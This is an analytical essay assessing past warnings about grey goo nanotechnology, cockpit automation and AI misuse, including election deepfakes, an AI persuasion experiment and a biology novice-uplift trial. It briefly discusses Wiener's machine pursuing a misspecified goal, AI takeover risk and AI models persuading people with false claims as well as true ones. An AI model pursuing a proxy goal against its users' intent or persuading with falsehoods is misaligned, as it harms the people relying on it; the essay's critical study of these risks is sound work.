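Drexler worried about replicators that could copy themselves outside a container. He wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Enthusiasts called this the grey goo problem, though he noted that the replicators need not be grey or gooey. He gave no date in that passage, and his warning was conditional, since he said the replicators could be impossible to stop "at least if we make no preparation".

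The doubling sum leaves out materials, energy, waste heat and errors. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that such sums treat the replicators as immortal. Suppose instead that half of all copies do not work. The population then grows by half every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours there are

1.5^36 ≈ 2.2 million,

about 30,000 times fewer. If each machine wore out after making one good copy, the population would not grow at all. Real bacteria can double about as fast as Drexler's replicators, but they haven't buried the Earth, because they soon run out of food or room.

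### How fast replicators could eat the world

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first serious attempt to quantify the danger. Freitas assumed that the replicators would be smaller than Drexler's and could copy themselves in 100 seconds. Ordinary rock contains too little energy to power such machines, so he expected them to consume living things for both carbon and fuel. The world has about 5 trillion tonnes of living matter.

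| What limits the replicators | Freitas's estimate |
|---|---|
| Copying speed alone | About 2 hours to convert all living matter |
| Spread on the wind from one place | About a month |
| Spread on the wind from a million places | About 40 minutes |
| Shortage of sulphur, which existing designs used | Copying up to 41 times slower |
| Waste heat, if the Earth warms by only 4°C | About 20 months |

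Waste heat produces the longest delay. Freitas allowed 100 million joules for each kilogram of living matter, or 5 × 10^23 joules in all. A planet 4°C warmer would radiate about 9.7 × 10^15 more watts into space, so getting rid of the heat would take

5 × 10^23 ÷ (9.7 × 10^15) ≈ 5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 20 months.

Freitas's estimate of 20 months assumes that the replicators work slowly enough to stay inconspicuous. By the same method, replicators that heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water could finish in roughly two weeks, but Freitas argued that fast replicators would be hot enough for satellites to detect early. His estimate also depends on how much energy the machines need. Drexler thought they might in theory need only a thousandth as much, which would cut the 20 months to about 14 hours, though Freitas knew of no design that came close.

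Freitas thought it highly unlikely that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would arise by accident, because designing one would take long and deliberate effort. People might still build one on purpose, and he relied on early detection and defensive nanorobots to counter that threat.

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to the debate. But he thought a worldwide defence would require far more advanced technology than the goo itself, so the goo could destroy the world many times over before the defence was ready. Yudkowsky (2000), replying on the same mailing list, agreed. McCluskey (2000), writing on another list, disputed the assumption that waste heat would have to slow the replicators, which nobody knew how to build.

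### Joy's essay and Smalley's fingers

Grey goo reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He wanted people to give up research into the most dangerous technologies, including self-replicating nanorobots. He also thought a defensive shield of nanorobots might malfunction and attack the living world it was meant to protect. Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban would fail and would mainly hold back responsible groups who might otherwise build defences. Michael Crichton's 2002 bestseller *Prey* featured swarms of tiny flying robots. University of Toronto Magazine describes Drexler's scenario as a "theoretical extreme" that science fiction writers had taken up.

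The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, tried to end the alarm by arguing that the machines could not work. In 2001 he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world", a claim that Freitas and Merkle quote and reject. He said that the assembler's arm would need fingers to hold every atom involved in a chemical reaction in order to control it, but that there wouldn't be room for that many fingers, and that atoms would stick to them.

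Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the four letters that resulted. Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers and did not need them. They would hold whole molecules in the right position to react, and the atoms in each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours, as they do in an enzyme. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that a water-based machine could not make steel or a silicon crystal. He added that a machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

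Drexler then described a factory with computers, conveyors and positioning devices, but no enzymes or roaming nanobots. It would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were needed. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably. He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had just read 30 school essays, of which nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most expressed deep worry about them.

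Neither man was neutral. Smalley feared that talk of danger would end public support for nanotechnology. Drexler wanted the United States to develop molecular manufacturing, and compared failing to do so to unilateral disarmament.

The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. He seems to have won the argument about water. Chemists run many controlled reactions in other liquids, and in a June 2004 letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water. But Smalley's doubt about the list of reactions was reasonable, and Drexler could settle it only by demonstrating the reactions. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the question and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such a system could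 carry out, how fast it would run or how many errors it would make.

### Factories that stay where they are

By 2004 Drexler was trying to calm the fear he had started. In June he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". They argued that a small factory could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still grow very quickly, but the machines inside would not be able to move about, feed on natural materials or mutate. A lathe can likewise make parts for another lathe but cannot spread by itself. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could, with great difficulty, build a dangerous replicator, and wanted governments to prohibit this. They were more worried about an arms race in other weapons made by the same methods.

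In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) says that factories without self-replicating machines would be safer, simpler and more efficient. He complains that talk of grey goo had "hampered rational public debate". That may be true, but he was one of the people most responsible for starting that talk.

In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academies for science and engineering, published a report that the government had requested. They found no evidence that anyone would be able to make self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about ordinary nanoparticles, which factories were already making and workers might breathe in. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* describes grey goo as "now considered unlikely, but still possible".

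### The dates that passed

Several people predicted when the technology would arrive. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed "no later than 2010", and reported that Drexler's rough figure was 2013. In about 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought molecular manufacturing could arrive within ten years. All these dates have passed. Researchers can use the tip of a microscope to move single atoms and to make or break particular chemical bonds, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself.

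Self-replicating nanorobots were not built by the dates forecast, and they may never be. Nobody has tested the claim that they could destroy the living world. The fear of a laboratory accident became much less credible, because Freitas, Phoenix and Drexler gave good reasons to think that nobody would build such a machine by mistake.

Precautions don't explain why no one built an assembler. No government banned the research, and in 2001 the United States began a nanotechnology programme costing billions of dollars. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler recalls that the programme seemed from a distance to be pursuing his vision but was doing something different. His supporters could say that nobody had seriously tried to build an assembler, partly because the idea of grey goo had made the subject embarrassing. But Zyvex, the company that employed Freitas in 2000, had set out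 to build one in 1997 and ended up selling laboratory tools and materials. One company's experience is limited evidence, but it suggests that the engineering was very hard.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

When he made his forecast, at about 20, Yudkowsky believed that somebody would almost certainly misuse nanotechnology, perhaps destroying the planet, and he wanted AI far more intelligent than humans to arrive first. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, understands this to be a large part of why the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded. Yudkowsky has since become one of the best-known people warning that AI will kill everyone, and Garfinkel describes him as virtually certain that it will.

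Garfinkel thought the two beliefs were strikingly alike, because in both cases Yudkowsky was much more confident than most people that a new technology would soon cause extinction. Garfinkel also cited a 2001 forecast that Yudkowsky's small team would build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger no more weight than that of any other clever person who had studied the subject for a long time. He still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

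One critic compared this to digging up somebody's old school essays, especially as Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age found an organisation because they expect a technology to kill everyone within about a decade. Another commenter said that disowning a bad forecast does not remove it from the record. But it should count for something if the forecaster has learned from the mistake. In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled that in 1999 he had predicted "nanowar, before 2015". He accepted that he had been plainly wrong, and said that almost nobody at the time gave a range of dates with probabilities.

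Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the method. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He argued that people with no embarrassing forecasts have often made no large claims, and that the main reason to listen to a thinker like Yudkowsky is to learn which ideas deserve attention. Readers can correct for the overconfidence. Garfinkel replied that being original is different from being accurate, and that it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Another commenter gave the example of preventing an extinction-level pandemic, which matters in only one future out of 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in half of them if the chance is 50%.

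Garfinkel openly cherry-picked his examples, and a list of only failures can't show how often Yudkowsky was right. He later conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel's two clearest examples also come from the same few years of Yudkowsky's youth. They are a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates and his near-certainty, but little reason to distrust AI researchers who never made a forecast about nanotechnology. Researchers can also measure progress in AI, whereas the assembler never got beyond designs and calculations.

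### Drexler's different view of AI

Drexler also turned to AI, but he does not share Yudkowsky's expectation of doom. In a 2019 report, he argued that very capable AI would probably come, at least at first, as a collection of services that each do a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a part. No single system would need goals of its own. He still thinks there is some risk of an AI takeover.

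They disagree partly about coherence arguments, with which Yudkowsky began an introductory talk in 2016. The arguments are roughly that others can exploit an AI whose choices are inconsistent, so a very capable AI will act as if it were pursuing a single consistent goal. Garfinkel cites Drexler among the critics who think we can learn little from such arguments about how real systems will behave. One of Drexler's reasons is that a collection of services need not act like one agent, even if each service is good at its own task.

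His argument resembles the one he and Phoenix made in 2004, that a factory can supply the goods without a free-roaming replicator. He argues that AI services can likewise supply the intelligence without an independent agent. If he is right, nobody needs to build the dangerous version of either technology, though somebody might still choose to.

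## Warnings about cockpit automation

By 1980, airliners were already flying for hours under automatic control. In June of that year, two researchers warned that devices meant to prevent human error could also cause it. Accidents in the following decades supported their warning, although flying also became much safer over that time.

In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA argued that engineers could now automate many of the pilots' tasks and needed to ask whether they should. Earl Wiener is a different person from Norbert Wiener, who had warned of factories without employees.

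One of their examples was a 1979 accident near Los Angeles. A small airliner had a device that detected a failed engine and turned its propeller blades edge-on to the wind, so that the pilots would not shut down the wrong engine. Shortly after take-off, a broken hose triggered the device on the right side, though that engine had not lost power. The pilots then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific. In another example, from 1972, a crew near Miami were so busy with a faulty indicator light that they did not notice the autopilot had disengaged, and they flew into the ground.

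Wiener and Curry had weaker evidence that pilots were losing their skills. They knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost skills, but instructors had noticed the loss in pilots who relied heavily on automatic equipment. One airline had doubled part of its training for co-pilots who were moving from a highly automated jet to an older one. Wiener and Curry suspected that automation "may have already passed the point of optimality", but they thought calling for a halt was unrealistic. They asked designers and airlines to proceed carefully and watch for trouble.

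### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why such trouble was likely. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

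Operators need practice to take over from a machine, but they get less of it once the machine does the work. A practised operator can adjust a process smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner again, and has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades without use. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but there is no time to do so in an emergency.

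Watching the automation is no easier, because experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and with more information, nobody can check them in real time.

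Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned the work by hand, because later generations would not have that experience. She thought the most successful automated systems might therefore need the most spending on training. The problem is especially serious in aircraft, because pilots have to keep flying while they look for a fault, whereas plant operators can often shut the plant down.

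### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) summarises the French investigators' findings. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was out of the cockpit, leaving two co-pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall alarm sounded for 54 seconds, but the pilots never understood what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

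According to FlightGlobal, the investigators thought a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude had probably contributed. This fits Bainbridge's argument well, because autopilots do nearly all the flying at that height and these pilots had to take over without warning.

Other causes of the Air France 447 crash fit the warnings about automation less well. The stall alarm stopped when the measured speed became very low, and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots had no instrument that directly showed the angle at which the wings met the air. Crews on other flights had also lost their speed readings to ice and kept control, so a sudden handover from the autopilot was dangerous but not usually fatal.

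Asiana Flight 214 hit a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three people died. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control and that the crew had not monitored the speed properly. It also blamed the complexity of the automatic throttle and autopilot, which Boeing's manuals did not describe adequately. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until descending to 1,000 feet. The NTSB concluded that the pilot was experienced but "lacked critical flying skills".

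However, he was still learning to fly the Boeing 777, and his instructor had never supervised a trainee on that aircraft. The equipment that normally guides aircraft to the runway was out of service, so he had to judge the descent by eye. Inexperience and poor supervision therefore explain part of the accident. The instruments also showed the falling speed, regardless of what the crew believed about the throttle.

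### The two 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a new system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. On each flight, false readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

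Indonesian investigators criticised Boeing for relying on one sensor, for its assumptions about how pilots would respond, and for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Ethiopian investigators also blamed MCAS. American investigators agreed that MCAS had contributed, but objected that the Ethiopian report did not adequately address the crew's mistakes.

These crashes only partly match the warning. The pilots were struggling with a faulty machine almost from take-off, so they had not become inattentive while watching a reliable one. The crashes are closer to another of Bainbridge's points, that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble. Boeing had left the pilots to deal with a failure it had not properly explained. Still, a human backup could work. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew kept control of the same aircraft with the same fault by cutting power to the motor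 that MCAS used.

### What pilots forget

Accidents alone can't show how common the weakness is, because investigators rarely study flights on which the pilots took over successfully. In 2014 the NASA researcher Stephen Casner and three colleagues published *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation.

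Most of the pilots could still handle the controls and read the instruments well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step or recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. Sixteen pilots is a small sample, but the result supports Bainbridge's warnings about knowledge and attention more than her warning about manual skill.

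In 2013, a working group that included airlines, manufacturers and pilots gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, a much larger review. The group studied 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 incident reports and observations from more than 9,000 flights. It found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene. Some misunderstood what the automation was doing, and some had difficulty flying by hand after it disconnected. But the group also found that automation had contributed significantly to safety and that pilots frequently dealt with problems before they led to an accident, both of which are easy to miss in accident reports.

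### More automation and fewer crashes

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jet airliners into four generations, each more automated than the last.

| Generation | In service from | Automation | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Navigation computers, electronic displays and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
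| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

These rates are ten-year averages. The averages for the first two generations end in about 1981 and 2008, so better training, airports and air traffic control may explain some of the later improvement. The third and fourth generations are easier to compare because both averages cover the ten years to 2025, but airlines with newer aircraft may also spend more on training and maintenance. Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

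Other counts show the same trend. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–25. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows that the fatal accident rate fell 60% between 2006–15 and 2016–25. Boeing and Airbus both leave out Air India Flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 241 people on board, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise Airbus's rate for 2025 from 0.09 to 0.11 per million flights, compared with 0.39 in 2005.

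None of this contradicts Bainbridge, who did not claim that automation would increase the total number of accidents. Suppose that pilots flying by hand would have ten fatal accidents over some period. Automation prevents eight of them, but causes a new one when a pilot has to take over unprepared. The total is then

10 − 8 + 1 = 3.

There are now 70% fewer accidents, but one in three is of the kind she described. As automation prevents more of the ordinary accidents, those caused by its own failures will make up a larger share of the rest, even if they become no more frequent.

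Boeing counts 1,115 deaths on board jets between 2016 and 2025, and the two 737 MAX crashes account for 31% of them. Adding the deaths on Air India 171 would lower the share to about 26%. An automatic system therefore contributed to at least a quarter of these deaths, in a decade when the fatal accident rate was lower than ever.

The effects of automation also depend on what it does. Wiener and Curry distinguished automation that flies the aircraft under the pilot's supervision from automation that monitors the pilot's own flying. Boredom and fading skills come mainly from the first kind. The ground proximity warning, which sounds when an aircraft is in danger of crashing into the ground, is an example of the second. Pilots complained about its false alarms, but Wiener and Curry noted a dramatic fall in such crashes after Congress made it compulsory in 1974.

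### Learning from crashes

The warnings probably contributed to the improvement. *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation* (Boehm-Davis, Curry and Wiener) reported on a workshop where NASA and the industry discussed which cockpit tasks to automate. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) later set out guidelines for NASA. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

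Accidents led to more specific changes. French investigators made 25 recommendations after the Air France crash, as The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447* reports. After the Asiana crash, American investigators recommended more manual flying, a better low-speed warning and a review of the 777's automatic controls, according to the safety magazine ISHN. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how far it could push the nose down. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and required pilots to train for the fault in a simulator.

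The number of accidents these measures prevented is hard to estimate because much else improved at the same time. Airlines on IATA's register of audited carriers had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, while other airlines had 2.55. This difference is consistent with precautions working, but the audit covers far more than automation, and the audited airlines may also have newer aircraft or use better airports.

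Learning from accidents can also be too slow. The Ethiopian crash came less than five months after the Lion Air crash, even though Boeing and the FAA had by then told pilots how to respond to the fault. Governments completed the investigation reports required by international rules for only 63% of accidents between 2019 and 2023. The industry could still learn from each crash because other people were able to correct the fault afterwards, which might not be true of the worst AI failures.

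### The verdict

Tests and accidents have supported most of Bainbridge's claims about attention and skill, though manual skills held up better than she expected. She gave no date or accident rate, which made her warning harder to disprove, but those claims were specific enough to test. Wiener and Curry were also right that automation could cause new kinds of error. Their suspicion that airliners already had too much automation in 1980 now looks mistaken, because more automated jets have had fewer fatal accidents.

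An airline that looked only at the fatal accident rate would call both papers false alarms and might cut its training in manual flying. Its pilots would then be less prepared the next time an autopilot disconnected over the ocean.

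## Warnings about AI models and agents

Bainbridge worried about people who have to take over when a machine fails. Norbert Wiener, who had predicted factories without employees, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) about a machine that works perfectly but pursues the wrong goal. Since 2019 people have also warned that propagandists and terrorists would misuse AI, and in 2023 many prominent researchers warned that it could cause human extinction.

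### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises production. Its owner could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles that nobody would buy, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener thought generals might also use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because a real nuclear war would probably leave nobody to learn from it. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine could win by those rules and still destroy the country.

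In both examples, people give the machine a purpose that only resembles what they want. The machine then acts too fast for them to stop it, or they have too little information to see that they should. Wiener wrote that before starting such a machine we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Many people dismissed this sort of fear because they thought a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. Wiener answered by citing a program that learned to play draughts from the record of its own games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

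Wiener gave no date for this warning, so nobody could fairly have called it a false alarm in 1970 or 1990. But he described the mechanism clearly enough for people to recognise it if it occurred, and something very similar happened in 2026. Most of the AI warnings that people could check before then were about human misuse.

### GPT-2 and fake news

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It could continue almost any passage a user typed in, sometimes convincingly for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or fake posts, and mass-produce spam and fraudulent messages.

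OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right, though people often recall the company claiming that the model was too dangerous to release. According to The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?*, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said the firm was "not sounding the alarm" yet, but that this might change after two or three more years of progress.

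OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 at once and larger ones in May and August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, says the delay was meant to give researchers time to reduce the risk of misuse, and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had not seen any do so. In a survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest model's 6.72, so there was little to gain from holding back only the largest.

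The delay probably does not explain why so little happened. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that several researchers copied all or part of OpenAI's work during 2019. After November anyone could download the full model, and still no flood of fake news followed. The warning was therefore a false alarm for GPT-2 itself. The precaution did little harm, since it delayed one model by nine months.

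OpenAI had also made the broader claim that this kind of technology was making it cheaper to produce fake content and run disinformation campaigns. In 2023 researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown and Stanford predicted that language models would "likely transform online influence operations", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tackles AI propaganda generated with tools like ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write long anti-American articles in Spanish, which mainstream Latin American news outlets then published. That is close to what OpenAI had feared in 2019, but it does not show that language models have transformed influence operations or that the articles persuaded readers.

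### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1.

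The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, drawn from a database kept by the magazine *Wired*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their results as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. (A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video made with AI.) In 39 of the cases, nobody was trying to deceive. For example, one candidate with laryngitis openly used an AI copy of his own voice to speak to voters.

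Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor. A separate count of false stories about the American election found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated ones. PolitiFact also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

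Kapoor and Narayanan argue that demand limits the effect of fakes. People look for stories that fit what they already believe and will accept even crude fakes that do, but a perfect fake rarely convinces people who believe otherwise. Kapoor and Narayanan deserve credit for correctly predicting, before 2024, that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse".

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries. It contains only cases that somebody noticed, and a fake video of a president is much easier to notice than a thousand social media comments written by a language model. A count of fakes also doesn't measure their effect, and one researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

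Precautions may also have helped. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many election questions, and American regulators fined the consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants usually made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because deception could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. If that is right, there could be more deception where nobody enforces the rules. But fear of punishment can't explain why simple fakes made without AI remained so common. The prediction that AI would destabilise the 2024 elections was mostly a false alarm, though it is somewhat uncertain how much the rules helped to prevent harm.

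### Can AI change people's minds?

Newer experiments suggest that people who worried about AI propaganda were right about what AI would be able to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

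| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

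In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, which is

21.3 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 3.2 times as much.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

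These results weaken part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, the claim that it is extremely hard to persuade people of falsehoods that go against their views. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. However, the proposals were matters of political opinion, while most deepfakes make false claims of fact. The participants were also paid to take part, and many voters would close such a conversation.

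Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, though the 0.4 could be due to chance. There was no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. A shift of 1.9 points could still matter in a close election if it applied to millions of voters, or if people had such conversations every week, but nobody has tested either. The claim about AI's capability has therefore held up for text conversations, but the claim that AI will sway elections remains open.

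### Novices in a biology laboratory

A more serious warning about misuse is that AI could help people with no scientific training make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this claim in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus.

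Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but that difference could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

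Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would succeed, so they expected AI to multiply the success rate by

27 ÷ 12 = 2.25.

They were clearly wrong about how hard the work was, but they may have been right about how much AI helps. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out that AI doubled the odds of success. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

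AI seems to help much more with work done on a computer than with work done by hand, which evidently takes more than knowing what to do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices using only the internet. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their trial's result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models built for biology make fewer errors, novices will probably change in how well they can get useful help from AI, and extra tools could make the models easier to use. The trial is good evidence that chatbots had not given beginners the skills of a virologist by the summer of 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

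### The charge of crying wolf

Critics often accuse people who warn of an AI catastrophe of crying wolf. At the end of 2024 Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, said that people were starting to discount such predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems that did not end the world. Whether it is fair to discount them for that reason depends on whether anyone had predicted that those systems would end the world.

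The two best-known warnings about AI gave no date or probability for the dangers they described. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter's claim that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks has held up well. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

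The laboratories did not pause, so a pause can't explain why no catastrophe followed. If the letter had predicted disaster from the next generation of models, it would now clearly be a false alarm.

One writer who is herself worried about AI looked for failed predictions of AI catastrophe. She checked several published accusations that people warning about AI were crying wolf, and none cited a specific forecast whose date had passed. She then asked for examples on Twitter and received none that met her standard. The closest was a claim, which she could not confirm, that a protest group had once said any model above a fairly modest size risked causing extinction and had since removed the statement from its website.

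She admitted that her search was not thorough. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and her followers mostly shared her concerns. Her standard was also strict, excluding vague predictions, and it would exclude Yudkowsky's failed forecast about nanotechnology because that was not about AI. So her result is decent evidence that failed predictions of AI catastrophe by a specific date are rarer than critics imply, but it does not show that there are none.

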